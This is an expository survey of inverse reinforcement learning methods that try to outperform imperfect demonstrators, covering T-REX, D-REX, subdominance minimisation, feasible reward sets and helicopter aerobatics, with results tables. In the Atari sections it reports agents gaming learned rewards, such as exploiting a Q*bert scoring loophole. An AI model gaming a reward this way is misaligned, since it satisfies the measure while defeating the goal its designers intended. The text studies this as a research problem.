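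### When the learner sees less than the demonstrator

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a smaller driving example to show both how an imitator can beat its demonstrator and how the proof can fail. A drone films a driver following another car. The driver should accelerate every time but, because of random slips, does so only 90% of the time. The reward is α for accelerating and 0 for not accelerating, so the driver earns 0.9α on average. A cloned policy also accelerates 90% of the time and earns the same average.

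Now suppose the learner knows that α is positive but not how large it is. Always accelerating then beats the driver for every possible α, and the IRL policy earns α. As with MWAL, the learner must know the sign. If α were negative, the same policy would do worse than the driver, because the driver's slips would increase the reward.

In a second version, the right action depends on whether the car in front is braking, which it does half the time. The driver sees its tail light, accelerates when the road is clear, holds back when it isn't, and so earns α every time. The drone's footage doesn't show the tail light, so the learner sees a driver who sometimes accelerates, sometimes doesn't, and succeeds either way. It concludes that the action makes no difference. If it then always accelerates, it succeeds only half the time and earns 0.5α on average, even though it is right about the sign of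 α.

Statisticians call the tail light an *unobserved confounder*, a hidden variable that affects both the action and the result. Bareinboim and colleagues deal with such variables by giving the learner a causal diagram, a graph showing which variables influence which others. The learner searches the diagram for a set of observed variables that it can base its actions on while still being able to work out the effects of those actions from the demonstrations. If such a set exists, the learner can run MWAL or GAIL using only those variables.

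In a simulation with hidden confounders, where the learner also knew that the reward increased with two of its five features, causal IRL consistently outperformed the demonstrator. A causal version of behavioural cloning matched the demonstrator, while the standard versions of cloning and IRL did worse. In the tail-light example, however, the learner sees nothing that could stand in for the light, so a diagram would show the problem but not solve it.

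### Beating every demonstration

MWAL compares the learner with the demonstrator's average. *Subdominance minimisation*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares the learner with each demonstration separately. It uses *cost features*, for which lower values are better. In the earlier moon-landing example, these might be the craft's distance from the landing pad and how fast it rotates. The learner tries to beat each demonstration on every cost feature by a margin.

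Let fₖ be the amount of cost feature k in a run. Shah and colleagues define the *subdominance* of the learner's run ξ relative to a demonstration ξ′ as

Σₖ max(0, αₖ(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ′)) + 1).

The term for feature k is zero only if the learner beats the demonstration on that feature by a margin of at least 1/αₖ, where αₖ is positive. Suppose a human pilot lands 3 metres from the pad with a rotation of 2 degrees per second, and the learner lands 1 metre away with a rotation of 1.5. If both margins are 1, the distance term is max(0, −2 + 1) = 0 and the rotation term is max(0, −0.5 + 1) = 0.5. The learner is better on both features, but it still has to reduce its rotation to beat the pilot by the full margin.

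If the subdominance is zero, the learner's run is at least as good as the demonstration under any non-negative feature weights, even if different pilots weigh the features differently. Shah and colleagues connect this to the economist Herbert Simon's theory of *satisficing*, in which people settle for behaviour they find acceptable instead of looking for the best. A run that is no worse than the pilot's own in any respect should be acceptable to that pilot.

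The method also makes the learner less sensitive to bad demonstrations. Once the learner beats a clumsy landing by the full margin, that landing adds nothing to the total, so it no longer affects training, whereas an average would always include it. Only demonstrations the learner hasn't beaten by the margin on some feature still matter, and Shah and colleagues call these *support demonstrations*.

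The number of support demonstrations also gives an estimate of how well the learner will do against new demonstrations. Under some technical conditions, if S of the N demonstrations are support demonstrations, the learner will on average satisfy at least a fraction 1 − S/N of new demonstrators from the same population. If 20 of 100 demonstrations are support demonstrations, this bound is 80%. The bound depends on the margin, and would not hold for a learner that only just tied with its training demonstrations.

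Zero subdominance may be impossible when the demonstrations are good in different ways. If one pilot lands very fast and another very smoothly, there may be no way to land that beats both pilots on both features. The learner then has to compromise, and the guarantee no longer covers every demonstration. Like MWAL, the method also depends on the designer giving each feature the correct sign. If someone valued a feature that the designer had listed as a cost, beating the demonstrations could make the result worse.

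### How wrong the reward can be

These guarantees concern rewards whose features the designer has chosen well. Brown and colleagues instead asked how accurate a learned reward has to be for an agent that optimises it to outperform the demonstrator. They suppose that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, which may themselves come from a neural network, and that it differs from the true reward by at most e in any state. The absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1. The learner is certain to beat the average demonstration if

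V(best policy) − V(demonstrations) > d + 2e/(1 − γ),

where all the returns are under the true reward. The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, d is the policy error, the largest gap on any single feature between the feature expectations of the best policy and those of the learner's policy.

The right side is an upper limit on the learner's shortfall. The difference in features can add at most d to this shortfall, because the weights are small. At each step, the reward error can make the best policy look worse than it is by up to e and the learner's policy look better by up to e, which adds up to at most 2e/(1 − γ) over a whole discounted run. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than this limit, the learner must outperform the demonstrator.

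With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01, the second term is 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. Suppose the best possible return is 80 and the learner finds the best policy under its learned reward. The policy error then drops out, because no other policy scores higher under that reward. The learner's true return is therefore at least 78, which beats a demonstrator who earns 60 by at least 18. If the demonstrator earns 79, the condition fails because the possible improvement of 1 is smaller than the error term of 2, and the learner may do slightly worse than the demonstrator.

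The term depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same reward error gives a term of 20. Syed and Schapire's guarantee includes a similar term for when their features can't express the true reward exactly.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be much stricter than needed. For example, a learned reward that is 0.01 too high in every state leads to exactly the same behaviour as the true reward, but still counts as having an error of 0.01. A more serious problem is that nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward. It still shows what a learner needs, and is a reason to look for evidence that reduces the reward error, such as rankings of the demonstrations.

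### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study whether demonstrators who all make mistakes can together reveal a reward under which the best behaviour is optimal. Their learner receives a *declared bound* for each demonstrator, which is an upper limit on that demonstrator's shortfall. The method doesn't assume anything about how the mistakes arise, so the demonstrators don't need to be noisily rational.

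Each demonstrator has a *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which that demonstrator's shortfall is within the declared bound. The learner keeps only the rewards that belong to all the sets. To make shortfalls comparable, Kim and colleagues consider only rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. They also scale returns by 1 − γ, so that a return is an average reward per step.

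Each new demonstrator can remove rewards from the shared set but never add any. If the declared bounds hold, the correct rewards always remain. The set shrinks whenever some remaining reward implies a shortfall for the newcomer that is larger than the newcomer's declared bound. For example, if the earlier demonstrators used 50 state-action pairs and a newcomer spends 20% of the time on other pairs, any declared bound below 0.2/50 = 0.004 will shrink the set.

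In the earlier two-action example, the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. A person who chooses A 73.1% of the time loses 0.269 per choice on average, so 0.27 is a valid upper bound on their average loss. Under the opposite reward, 1 for B and 0 for A, the same person would lose 0.731 per choice. This exceeds the bound, so the learner rejects the opposite reward.

A person whose consistent bias leads them to choose B 73.1% of the time loses 0.731 per choice on average, so a correct upper bound on their loss must be at least that high. Under the opposite reward, this person would lose only 0.269, which is within the bound, so the learner can't rule that reward out. Upper bounds can eliminate only rewards under which the demonstrator loses more than the bound allows. To correct the bias, the learner would need more information, such as that this person does worse than someone choosing at random.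 Kim and colleagues' method can include comparisons of this kind.

#### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure success by how far, at worst, the truly best behaviour could fall short of optimal under any reward remaining in the shared set. If this worst-case gap is zero, that behaviour is optimal under every remaining reward.

Their first recovery theorem applies when the demonstrators are close to the best behaviour. The learner may combine them, for example by imagining someone who behaves like each of two demonstrators half the time. For any combination, the worst-case gap is at most the combination's distance from the best behaviour plus the average of the declared bounds. The distance is the sum of the differences in how much time the combination and the best behaviour spend on each state-action pair. In a task with a single repeated choice, a demonstrator who takes the best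 action 99% of the time is at a distance of 0.02. If this demonstrator's declared bound is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.03.

The second theorem doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to the best behaviour. It requires the demonstrators to cover the possible errors between them. Take any wrong reward, meaning one under which the best behaviour falls short by more than some tolerance δ. For each of these there must be a correct reward and a demonstrator that satisfy two conditions:

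- Under the correct reward, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of the declared bound.
- Changing from the correct reward to the wrong one increases the return of the best behaviour by more than it increases the demonstrator's.

The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward is then the sum of three amounts: the best behaviour's shortfall, which is more than δ; the increase from the second condition, which is more than zero; and the demonstrator's shortfall under the correct reward, which is at least the bound minus δ. The total is more than the bound, so the learner rejects the wrong reward. If the learner rejects every wrong reward in this way, the worst-case gap is at most δ. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

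The first condition is demanding because the theorem applies only if someone knows almost exactly how badly certain demonstrators perform, which is hard to know without already having the true reward. A generous bound is safe, but it leaves wrong rewards in the set.

#### Where maximum-entropy and ranking methods fail

Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which other methods perform badly while the first theorem guarantees that theirs does well. Their case for maximum-entropy IRL is a single choice between two actions. One good demonstrator nearly always takes the better action, and several bad ones always take the worse. The bad demonstrators' declared bounds are so loose that only the good demonstrator affects the feasible set. Maximum-entropy IRL fits one reward to everyone's choices, so the bad demonstrators can outweigh the good one.

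A few bad demonstrators are enough to make the method prefer the worse action. Suppose one good demonstrator is right 99% of the time, two bad ones almost always choose the worse action, and the method treats all three as noisily rational with β = 1. Only 33% of the choices favor the better action, so the method assigns the worse action a higher value, by ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.71. Giving the bad demonstrators a lower β would reduce their influence, but for any fixed positive values of β, enough bad demonstrators would still give the worse action the higher value.

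The counterexample for ranking methods has three actions. One demonstrator always takes the best action, another always takes the worst, and two more take the middle action about 95% of the time and the best action otherwise. The learner receives three comparisons, which correctly rank each of the other demonstrators above the worst one. Because more of these comparisons favour the middle action, the method gives that action all the reward and the best action none. A single comparison between the best demonstrator and either of the two who mostly take the middle action would have put the best action first, but the rankings don't include one.

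#### Experiments

The first experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent from one square to another. Demonstrators used only the portals they knew. In one case, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew one portal, different from the others', so none came close to the best behaviour. Each demonstrator supplied 100 runs of 40 steps and had a declared bound of 0.1. The table shows how far the best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

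| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible reward sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A different portal each | Feasible reward sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| A different portal each | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one portal, adding more demonstrators hardly helped maximum-entropy IRL, because most of the data at each portal came from demonstrators who ignored it. The feasible-set method combined what the demonstrators knew and came close to a reward that supports using all 20 portals.

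In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of these tools and made dummy calls in place of the others. Kim and colleagues then measured how often the trained model preferred the correct answer to one with at most one mistake. A model that gave every answer the same score would get 50%.

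The feasible-set method preferred the correct answer 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, for an average of 70.2%. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, which is worse than chance, because it learned to favour the mistakes most of its demonstrators made.

Both experiments tested the learned reward, but neither trained an agent on it to see whether the agent beat the demonstrators. Another weakness is that the grid measure would give a perfect score of zero to a reward that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing, from the shared set, the one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. This rule assumes that the demonstrators are better than the baseline. For the biased person above, it would choose the reward that favours B.

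They acknowledge that declared bounds may not be available in practice. If so, they suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while checking the results on separate data. But the designer then needs a way to recognise good results, which again has to come from outside the demonstrations.

### What each guarantee takes as given

The table lists what each result needs besides the demonstrator's behaviour. Most of the methods also need the transition probabilities or a simulator in which the agent can practise.

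| Method or result | What it guarantees | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | A return within ε of the demonstrator's, above or below | The features that make up the reward |
| MWAL | At least the demonstrator's return plus v*, minus an error | The features and the sign of each one |
| Causal IRL | At least the demonstrator's return, and more if the learner knows enough about the reward | A family of rewards that includes the true one, and a causal diagram that includes the hidden variables |
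| Subdominance minimisation | No higher cost than any demonstration for which subdominance is zero | Cost features of which less is never worse |
| Brown and colleagues' condition | A higher return than the average demonstration | A small enough reward error, a good enough planner and a demonstrator with enough room for improvement |
| Feasible reward sets | The best behaviour is close to optimal under every remaining reward | An honest bound on each demonstrator's shortfall, and either a near-optimal combination of demonstrators or tight bounds with wide coverage |

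## How far have experiments gone beyond their demonstrators?

Learners have outperformed their demonstrators in many experiments, sometimes scoring several times as high. But most of the demonstrators were partly trained computer programs that played badly, and the learners usually played worse than an average human. The best evidence that a learner can outperform a skilled person comes from a radio-controlled helicopter that learned aerobatics.

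### Learning aerobatics from an expert pilot

Even an expert pilot rarely flies a perfect loop, but repeated attempts tend to go wrong in different ways. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) used this in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* to work out the trajectory their pilot intended, meaning the full sequence of positions, orientations, speeds and control movements. They treated every recorded flight as an imperfect copy of that one trajectory.

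Simply averaging the flights would not recover that trajectory. The pilot flies some parts faster on one attempt than on another, so ten seconds in, the helicopter may be upside down in one recording and upright in the next. The average of several real flights may also be physically impossible. Coates and colleagues therefore assumed that

recorded point = intended point + slow drift + random error,

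and that the intended points roughly obey a model of how the helicopter moves. Their algorithm repeats two steps until the answer settles:

1. Stretch or compress time in each recording so that its points line up with the current estimate of the intended trajectory.
2. Use the aligned recordings and the model to update the estimates of the noise and the intended trajectory.

The team also gave the algorithm some advice, such as that a flip should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane. They did not specify that loops should be round, but the inferred loops were rounder and more regular than the pilot's. The team also used the aligned recordings to correct the model, whose predictions of acceleration had been badly wrong during violent manoeuvres. A controller then flew the helicopter under a reward function that penalised any departure from the inferred trajectory.

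*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the complete system. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team used roughly the best five flights. The helicopter then followed the target trajectory, typically more consistently than the pilot had, and the pilot agreed that it flew better than the demonstrations. One of the hardest manoeuvres was the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail pointing at the ground. The team had repeatedly failed to fly it with a hand-designed trajectory, but the learned trajectory worked on the first attempt, and the result was significantly better than the pilot's own tic-tocs.

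The comparison with the pilot is based on plots of the flight paths and the pilot's opinion. The most striking result is that the spread in position during rolls was about 2.3 metres with the new controller and 4.6 metres with the team's previous one, but this doesn't compare the controller with the pilot. The method is also not IRL in the strict sense, since it infers a path and the engineers supply the reward for following it. Its advantage comes from steadier execution and, as with the darts player, from averaging out errors. Averaging five flights reduces independent errors to about 45% of their original size, but an error that the pilot makes every time remains unless someone's advice removes it.

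Abbeel and colleagues' helicopter performed one manoeuvre that nobody had demonstrated to it. In this manoeuvre, called the *chaos*, a helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees per second. The team started from demonstrations of ordinary flips and redesigned the controller to handle the spin separately, so the result owed as much to their engineering as to the learning.

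### How T-REX learns from rankings

An airshow only requires the learner to follow a path, but most tasks require it to judge situations that appear in no demonstration. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation). Standard IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrations score highly, whereas T-REX looks for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Such a reward may also be able to score behaviour that is better than any of the demonstrations.

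For the Atari video games in their main experiment, the method works as follows:

1. Collect 12 demonstrations and rank them from worst to best, which gives 66 pairs.
2. Pick pairs of demonstrations at random and cut a short snippet of 50 to 100 observations from each. Label the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
3. Train a neural network to assign a reward to each observation, so that the better snippet in each pair has the higher total.
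4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning to collect as much of this learned reward as possible.

Step 3 uses a *pairwise ranking loss*. Let Rᵢ and Rⱼ be the total rewards that the network gives to snippets i and j, where j is the better one. The network's predicted probability that j is better is

P(j better than i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)),

and training minimises the sum of −ln P over all the pairs. If the network gives the better snippet a total of 2 and the worse one a total of 1, then P is 0.731 and the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round, P is 0.269 and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the two totals apart in the right direction. The formula is the noisily rational one with β = 1, applied to a choice between two recordings.

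Cutting 12 demonstrations into snippets yields thousands of training pairs, 6,000 in most of the games. Some labels are wrong, because a good game can contain a bad stretch. To reduce this problem, the snippet from the better game never starts earlier than the one from the worse game. Otherwise the network might be trained to rate the opening of a good game above the late stages of a poor one, where the player had made more progress. The rule also encourages rewards that rise as a game advances.

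T-REX's reward network is given only the screen, not the demonstrator's control inputs. The score and the number of lives are hidden, so the network can't learn to read the score. Training it takes much less computation than earlier IRL methods did, because they had to solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward, while T-REX runs reinforcement learning only once, at the end.

### Results on Atari games

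In their main experiment, Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from programs at successive stages of learning to play from the true score, and ranked the demonstrations by that score. The table compares their results with the average human scores listed in *Atari-5* (2022), a paper on the same collection of games.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 16,926.5 |
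| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 30.5 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 860.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 30,826.4 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 14.6 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 13,455.0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 42,054.7 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,668.7 |

T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four of them it scored more than twice as high. Imitation methods did far worse. A form of behavioural cloning scored below the average demonstration in every game, and GAIL did so in every game except Space Invaders. Each T-REX score is an average over 30 plays from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may have scored lower.

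T-REX scored zero on Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and fights enemies. Its learned reward did not generalize to better play than the demonstrations showed. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner, so the agent improved on its demonstrator but still lost.

The agent got its huge score on Q*bert by repeatedly luring Coily, an enemy that chases the player, into jumping off the edge of the board, which earns points. No demonstration contained this trick, and the learned reward predicted the true score poorly in this game. The agent outscored its demonstrators, but this is weak evidence that T-REX had inferred their goal.

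#### Average players and record holders

T-REX passed the average human score only on Breakout and Q*bert, and even that standard is modest. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) describe the usual human baseline as a beginner's and argue that calling an agent superhuman for beating it is misleading. On a scale where random play is 0% and the baseline is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. Some of the gap reflects playing time rather than skill, because the records came from hours of play and researchers often stop an agent after 30 minutes.

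*Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists records of 864 for Breakout and 9,500 for Enduro. T-REX scored about a quarter of the record on Breakout and about 6% on Enduro. On Breakout, then, T-REX clearly outperformed both its demonstrator and an average player, but it was not superhuman.

Agents that learn from the true score do much better at these games. *Agent57* (2020) reports that its agent scored about 790 on Breakout, 114,736 on Hero and 300,510 on Beam Rider. An agent can therefore do well at Hero when it trains on the true score. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from having to learn the reward, because Agent57 trained on around 100 billion frames and T-REX's agents on 50 million.

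#### Simulated robots

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. They varied the quality of the demonstrations by using only the worst ones from a program's training history. In a second version, they ranked the demonstrations by when the program produced them, assuming later attempts were better. The figures are distances travelled, and the last column shows what the same reinforcement learning method achieved with the true reward.

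| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true reward | T-REX, ranked by time | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 | 199.11 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 | 15.94 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 | 15.94 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 | 182.23 |
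| Ant, worst 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 | 182.23 |

On Hopper, the learned reward worked almost as well as the true one. On HalfCheetah, the result depended on the demonstrations. The robot crawled in the worst nine, and T-REX learned to crawl nearly four times as far but never learned to run upright. Results on Ant were poor throughout, and the agent fell far behind its demonstrator when the demonstrations were better.

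Ranking demonstrations by time is promising because nobody has to judge them. It only requires a record of someone getting better at a task, such as a beginner practising. The ranking would mislead the learner if the demonstrator grew tired or picked up bad habits.

### People as demonstrators and as judges

Brown and colleagues then used people instead of programs, first to play the games and then to judge the play. For the first test, they selected from a public collection 12 recordings of novices playing each of five Atari games, and ranked them by true score.

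| Game | Best novice game | T-REX | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 | 4,753.3 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 550.7 | 6,951.6 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869.2 | 13,455.0 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092.0 | 1,668.7 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000.2 | 17,667.9 |

T-REX beat the best novice score in three of the five games, and in Video Pinball it also beat the average human score. The two games where it fell short are, like Hero, maze games in which the player has to balance several aims, such as collecting objects while avoiding enemies. The novices scored well below the human average in every game, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

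For the second test, the team reused the demonstrations by programs but paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge them. The workers read a short description of each game's goal, watched two videos and chose the better performance. Each pair received six votes, and the team discarded pairs with no majority for either video. The paper reports that the resulting rankings were 63% to 88% accurate, although its detailed results give 58.6% for Enduro.

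T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. It failed on Hero again, and its Enduro score fell from 586.8 with true rankings to 0.03. On Pong it lost by 13 points on average, worse than the best demonstration. Ranking accuracy alone doesn't explain these results, since T-REX succeeded on Beam Rider with rankings that were only 63% accurate but failed on Pong with rankings that were almost 80% accurate.

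This test supports the idea that people can judge results they did not produce, even when their judgments contain many errors. In a separate experiment with Hopper, T-REX appeared to tolerate wrong labels on up to about 15% of pairs. But Brown and colleagues did not test human rankings of human demonstrations, which a task without a known score would require. They ranked the human demonstrations by the true score, and people ranked only demonstrations produced by programs.

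The T-REX results also show how much depends on the choice of demonstrator. An earlier method used demonstrations that were on average 38 times better than T-REX's, plus 3,400 preference labels, but beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. On Q*bert, its best demonstration scored 99,450 and its agent scored 14,000. T-REX scored 32,345.8, which is 40 times its own best demonstration but only a third of the earlier method's best demonstration. A weak demonstrator leaves the learner a lot of room to improve, which the sufficient condition for beating a demonstrator requires.

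### Why rankings reduce reward ambiguity

Brown and colleagues explained in their theoretical work why a learner can infer more from a ranking than from a good demonstration. If a walker always takes the seven-minute route to the station, a learner can infer that this route is the best one, but not whether the walker would prefer a ten-minute route or a two-hour detour if the city closed it. A ranking of all three routes would also show which of the other two the walker prefers.

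The mathematics is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of features. If someone ranks demonstration j above demonstration i, the true weights w must satisfy

w · (μⱼ − μᵢ) > 0,

where μᵢ and μⱼ are the discounted feature totals of the two demonstrations. This inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two with a flat boundary, and the learner can discard everything on the wrong side.

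The earlier example of a walker with two features, time saved and shops passed, shows what a ranking can add. MWAL's choice of a walk with totals of (7, 6) over one with (5, 5) relied on the assumption that both features were good. If the walker ranks the first walk higher, 2w₁ + w₂ must be positive. That rules out the troublesome weights of (0.2, −0.8), for which the sum is −0.4. The ranking doesn't show whether the walker likes shops, but the learner can choose between these two walks without that information.

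Brown and colleagues measure reward ambiguity as the volume of weights that remain possible. They prove that a complete ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the best policy, because the ranking includes every comparison between the best policy and the others, and adds comparisons among the others.

They also estimate how quickly the ambiguity shrinks. If each comparison cuts the space at random, it removes on average half of the wrong rewards that are left, so after k comparisons the remaining share is 1/2ᵏ. To remove x% of the ambiguity, the learner needs

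k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

comparisons. For 90%, this is log₂ 10, or about 3.3, so four comparisons are enough. Removing 99% takes seven.

Real comparisons are less informative than random ones. As a program learns to play Breakout, it survives longer, destroys more bricks and scores more points in each successive demonstration. Comparing the demonstrations can't show which of these matters, because all three increase together. T-REX had 66 correctly ranked pairs for Hero, many more than the formula requires, and still learned a useless reward. The estimate also assumes that the learner already has the right features, whereas T-REX has to find them in the images.

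### D-REX: rankings made from noise

Ranking demonstrations takes time, and it is hard to rank attempts of similar quality. Brown and colleagues' second algorithm, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), makes its own rankings:

1. Train a policy on the unranked demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the cloned policy with different amounts of noise. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise does what it learned from the demonstrator.
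3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Apply T-REX to these rankings.

For Atari, the team did 20 runs at each of five noise levels from 0.02 to 1, which turned ten demonstrations into 100 ranked ones. For the simulated robots, they started from a single demonstration. The learner treats features that become rarer as the noise increases as probably good, and it can ignore features that are equally common at all noise levels.

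The method assumes that the demonstrator is clearly better than chance and that more noise makes performance worse. Brown and colleagues support the second assumption with a simple calculation. Suppose the cloned policy takes the best action with probability q, and that there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes is then

T × (1 − q(1 − ε)).

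With q = 0.8 and 100 steps, the policy makes 20 mistakes without noise, 60 with ε = 0.5 and 100 when it acts entirely at random. In the team's tests on simulated robots and Atari games, performance declined in much the same steady way as noise increased.

Noise doesn't always make performance worse, however. The person with a consistent bias, described earlier, chose the worse action, B, 73.1% of the time and earned 0.269 per choice. Choosing at random earns 0.5, so adding noise to a copy of this person improves it. D-REX would still rank the noisier copies lower, and so would give B the higher reward. The same problem can affect a demonstrator who is good overall. A walker who habitually takes one slow street still reaches the station far sooner than someone wandering at random. Noise makes the walk longer and also makes the slow street less common, so the learned reward may wrongly favor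 that street.

The demonstrators were again partly trained programs. The table compares their best demonstrations with the cloned policy and with the best of three D-REX training runs.

| Task | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,072.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | −115.9 | 972.9 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216.0 | 1,268.6 | 7,220.0 |
| Breakout | 59.0 | 29.75 | 94.7 |
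| Enduro | 134.0 | 83.4 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 14.0 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850.0 | 1,013.75 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 720.0 | 530.0 | 801.0 |
| Space Invaders | 930.0 | 426.5 | 1,122.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the demonstrator won but the trained agent lost. On Q*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Across the Atari games other than Q*bert, the average gain over the best demonstration was 39%, including the drop on Pong. Only the scores on Breakout and Q*bert exceed the human averages in *Atari-5*.

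Brown and colleagues tested whether D-REX had simply learned to stay alive, since a noisy player usually dies sooner. They trained agents that received one point for every moment of play. D-REX did better in every game except Pong, so in the other games its reward contained more than a survival bonus. The Hopper result is less secure, because D-REX's scores there had a standard deviation of 1,574 and GAIL did better, with an average of 2,700.

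These results are the best evidence that a learner can sometimes surpass a demonstrator without rankings, scores or human advice. However, a half-trained program may suit D-REX unusually well as a demonstrator if its mistakes are scattered, like the noise the method adds. Brown and colleagues did not report a test with human demonstrators, whose mistakes may be more regular.

Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, model a poor demonstration as the work of someone who misjudges the rewards by a random amount. They derive a condition for surpassing such a demonstrator without the theory's restriction that the reward be a weighted sum of features. They report better results than earlier methods of this kind on continuous control tasks and tasks with a fixed set of actions. The random misjudgments follow a Gumbel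 distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. Adding independent Gumbel errors to the values of the available options produces choices that follow the noisily rational formula, so the approach still treats mistakes as random.

### Trying to satisfy every demonstrator

Shah and colleagues tested subdominance minimisation, which tries to beat each demonstration on every cost feature, as a training signal for neural-network policies. Their method compares the policy's latest attempts with the demonstrations and uses reinforcement learning to reduce the remaining subdominance, without a learned reward. It also needs a list of cost features, which the researchers chose by hand. For a simulated lunar lander, these include the squares of the craft's position, speed and tilt.

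For each of five simulated tasks, the researchers used 100 demonstrations from partly trained programs. For the lunar lander, they also collected demonstrations from human non-experts who steered with a video game controller. The table shows true returns. The average covers demonstrations the learner had not seen in training.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Subdominance method | T-REX |
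|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 194 | 198 | 199 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | 268 | −171 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,470 | 1,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,591 | 1,017 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 1,688 | 20 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 303 | 193 | −569 |

The subdominance method beat the average demonstration in all six cases but the best demonstration in only two, Cartpole and HalfCheetah. Its advantage over the human players was 20 points, or about 12%, and the best human landing still scored far higher than the method did. The method's results were much more consistent than the players', with a standard deviation of 5 compared with 118. Every other method in the comparison scored below zero on the human data, as did three of the four other versions of the subdominance method. The fourth scored only 6.

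T-REX performed much worse here than in its creators' experiments, although Shah and colleagues did not tune any of the methods extensively. The two approaches also differed in Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. T-REX kept the pole upright almost perfectly, but it moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrators did. Its official score was near the maximum, but a demonstrator who also cared about keeping the cart still might have rejected the result. T-REX's runs matched or beat a demonstration on every cost feature only about 4% as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did.

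## Can behaviour alone show which actions are mistakes?

Behaviour alone cannot show which actions are mistakes, because any record of what a person did fits many combinations of aims and failings. Combinations that fit equally well can lead an agent to act in opposite ways. To choose between them, a learner has to assume something about people that it can't learn from their behaviour.

### The easy goal inference problem

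Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment that removes the practical difficulties of IRL. In it, a learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable account of roughly what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* and considered it wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

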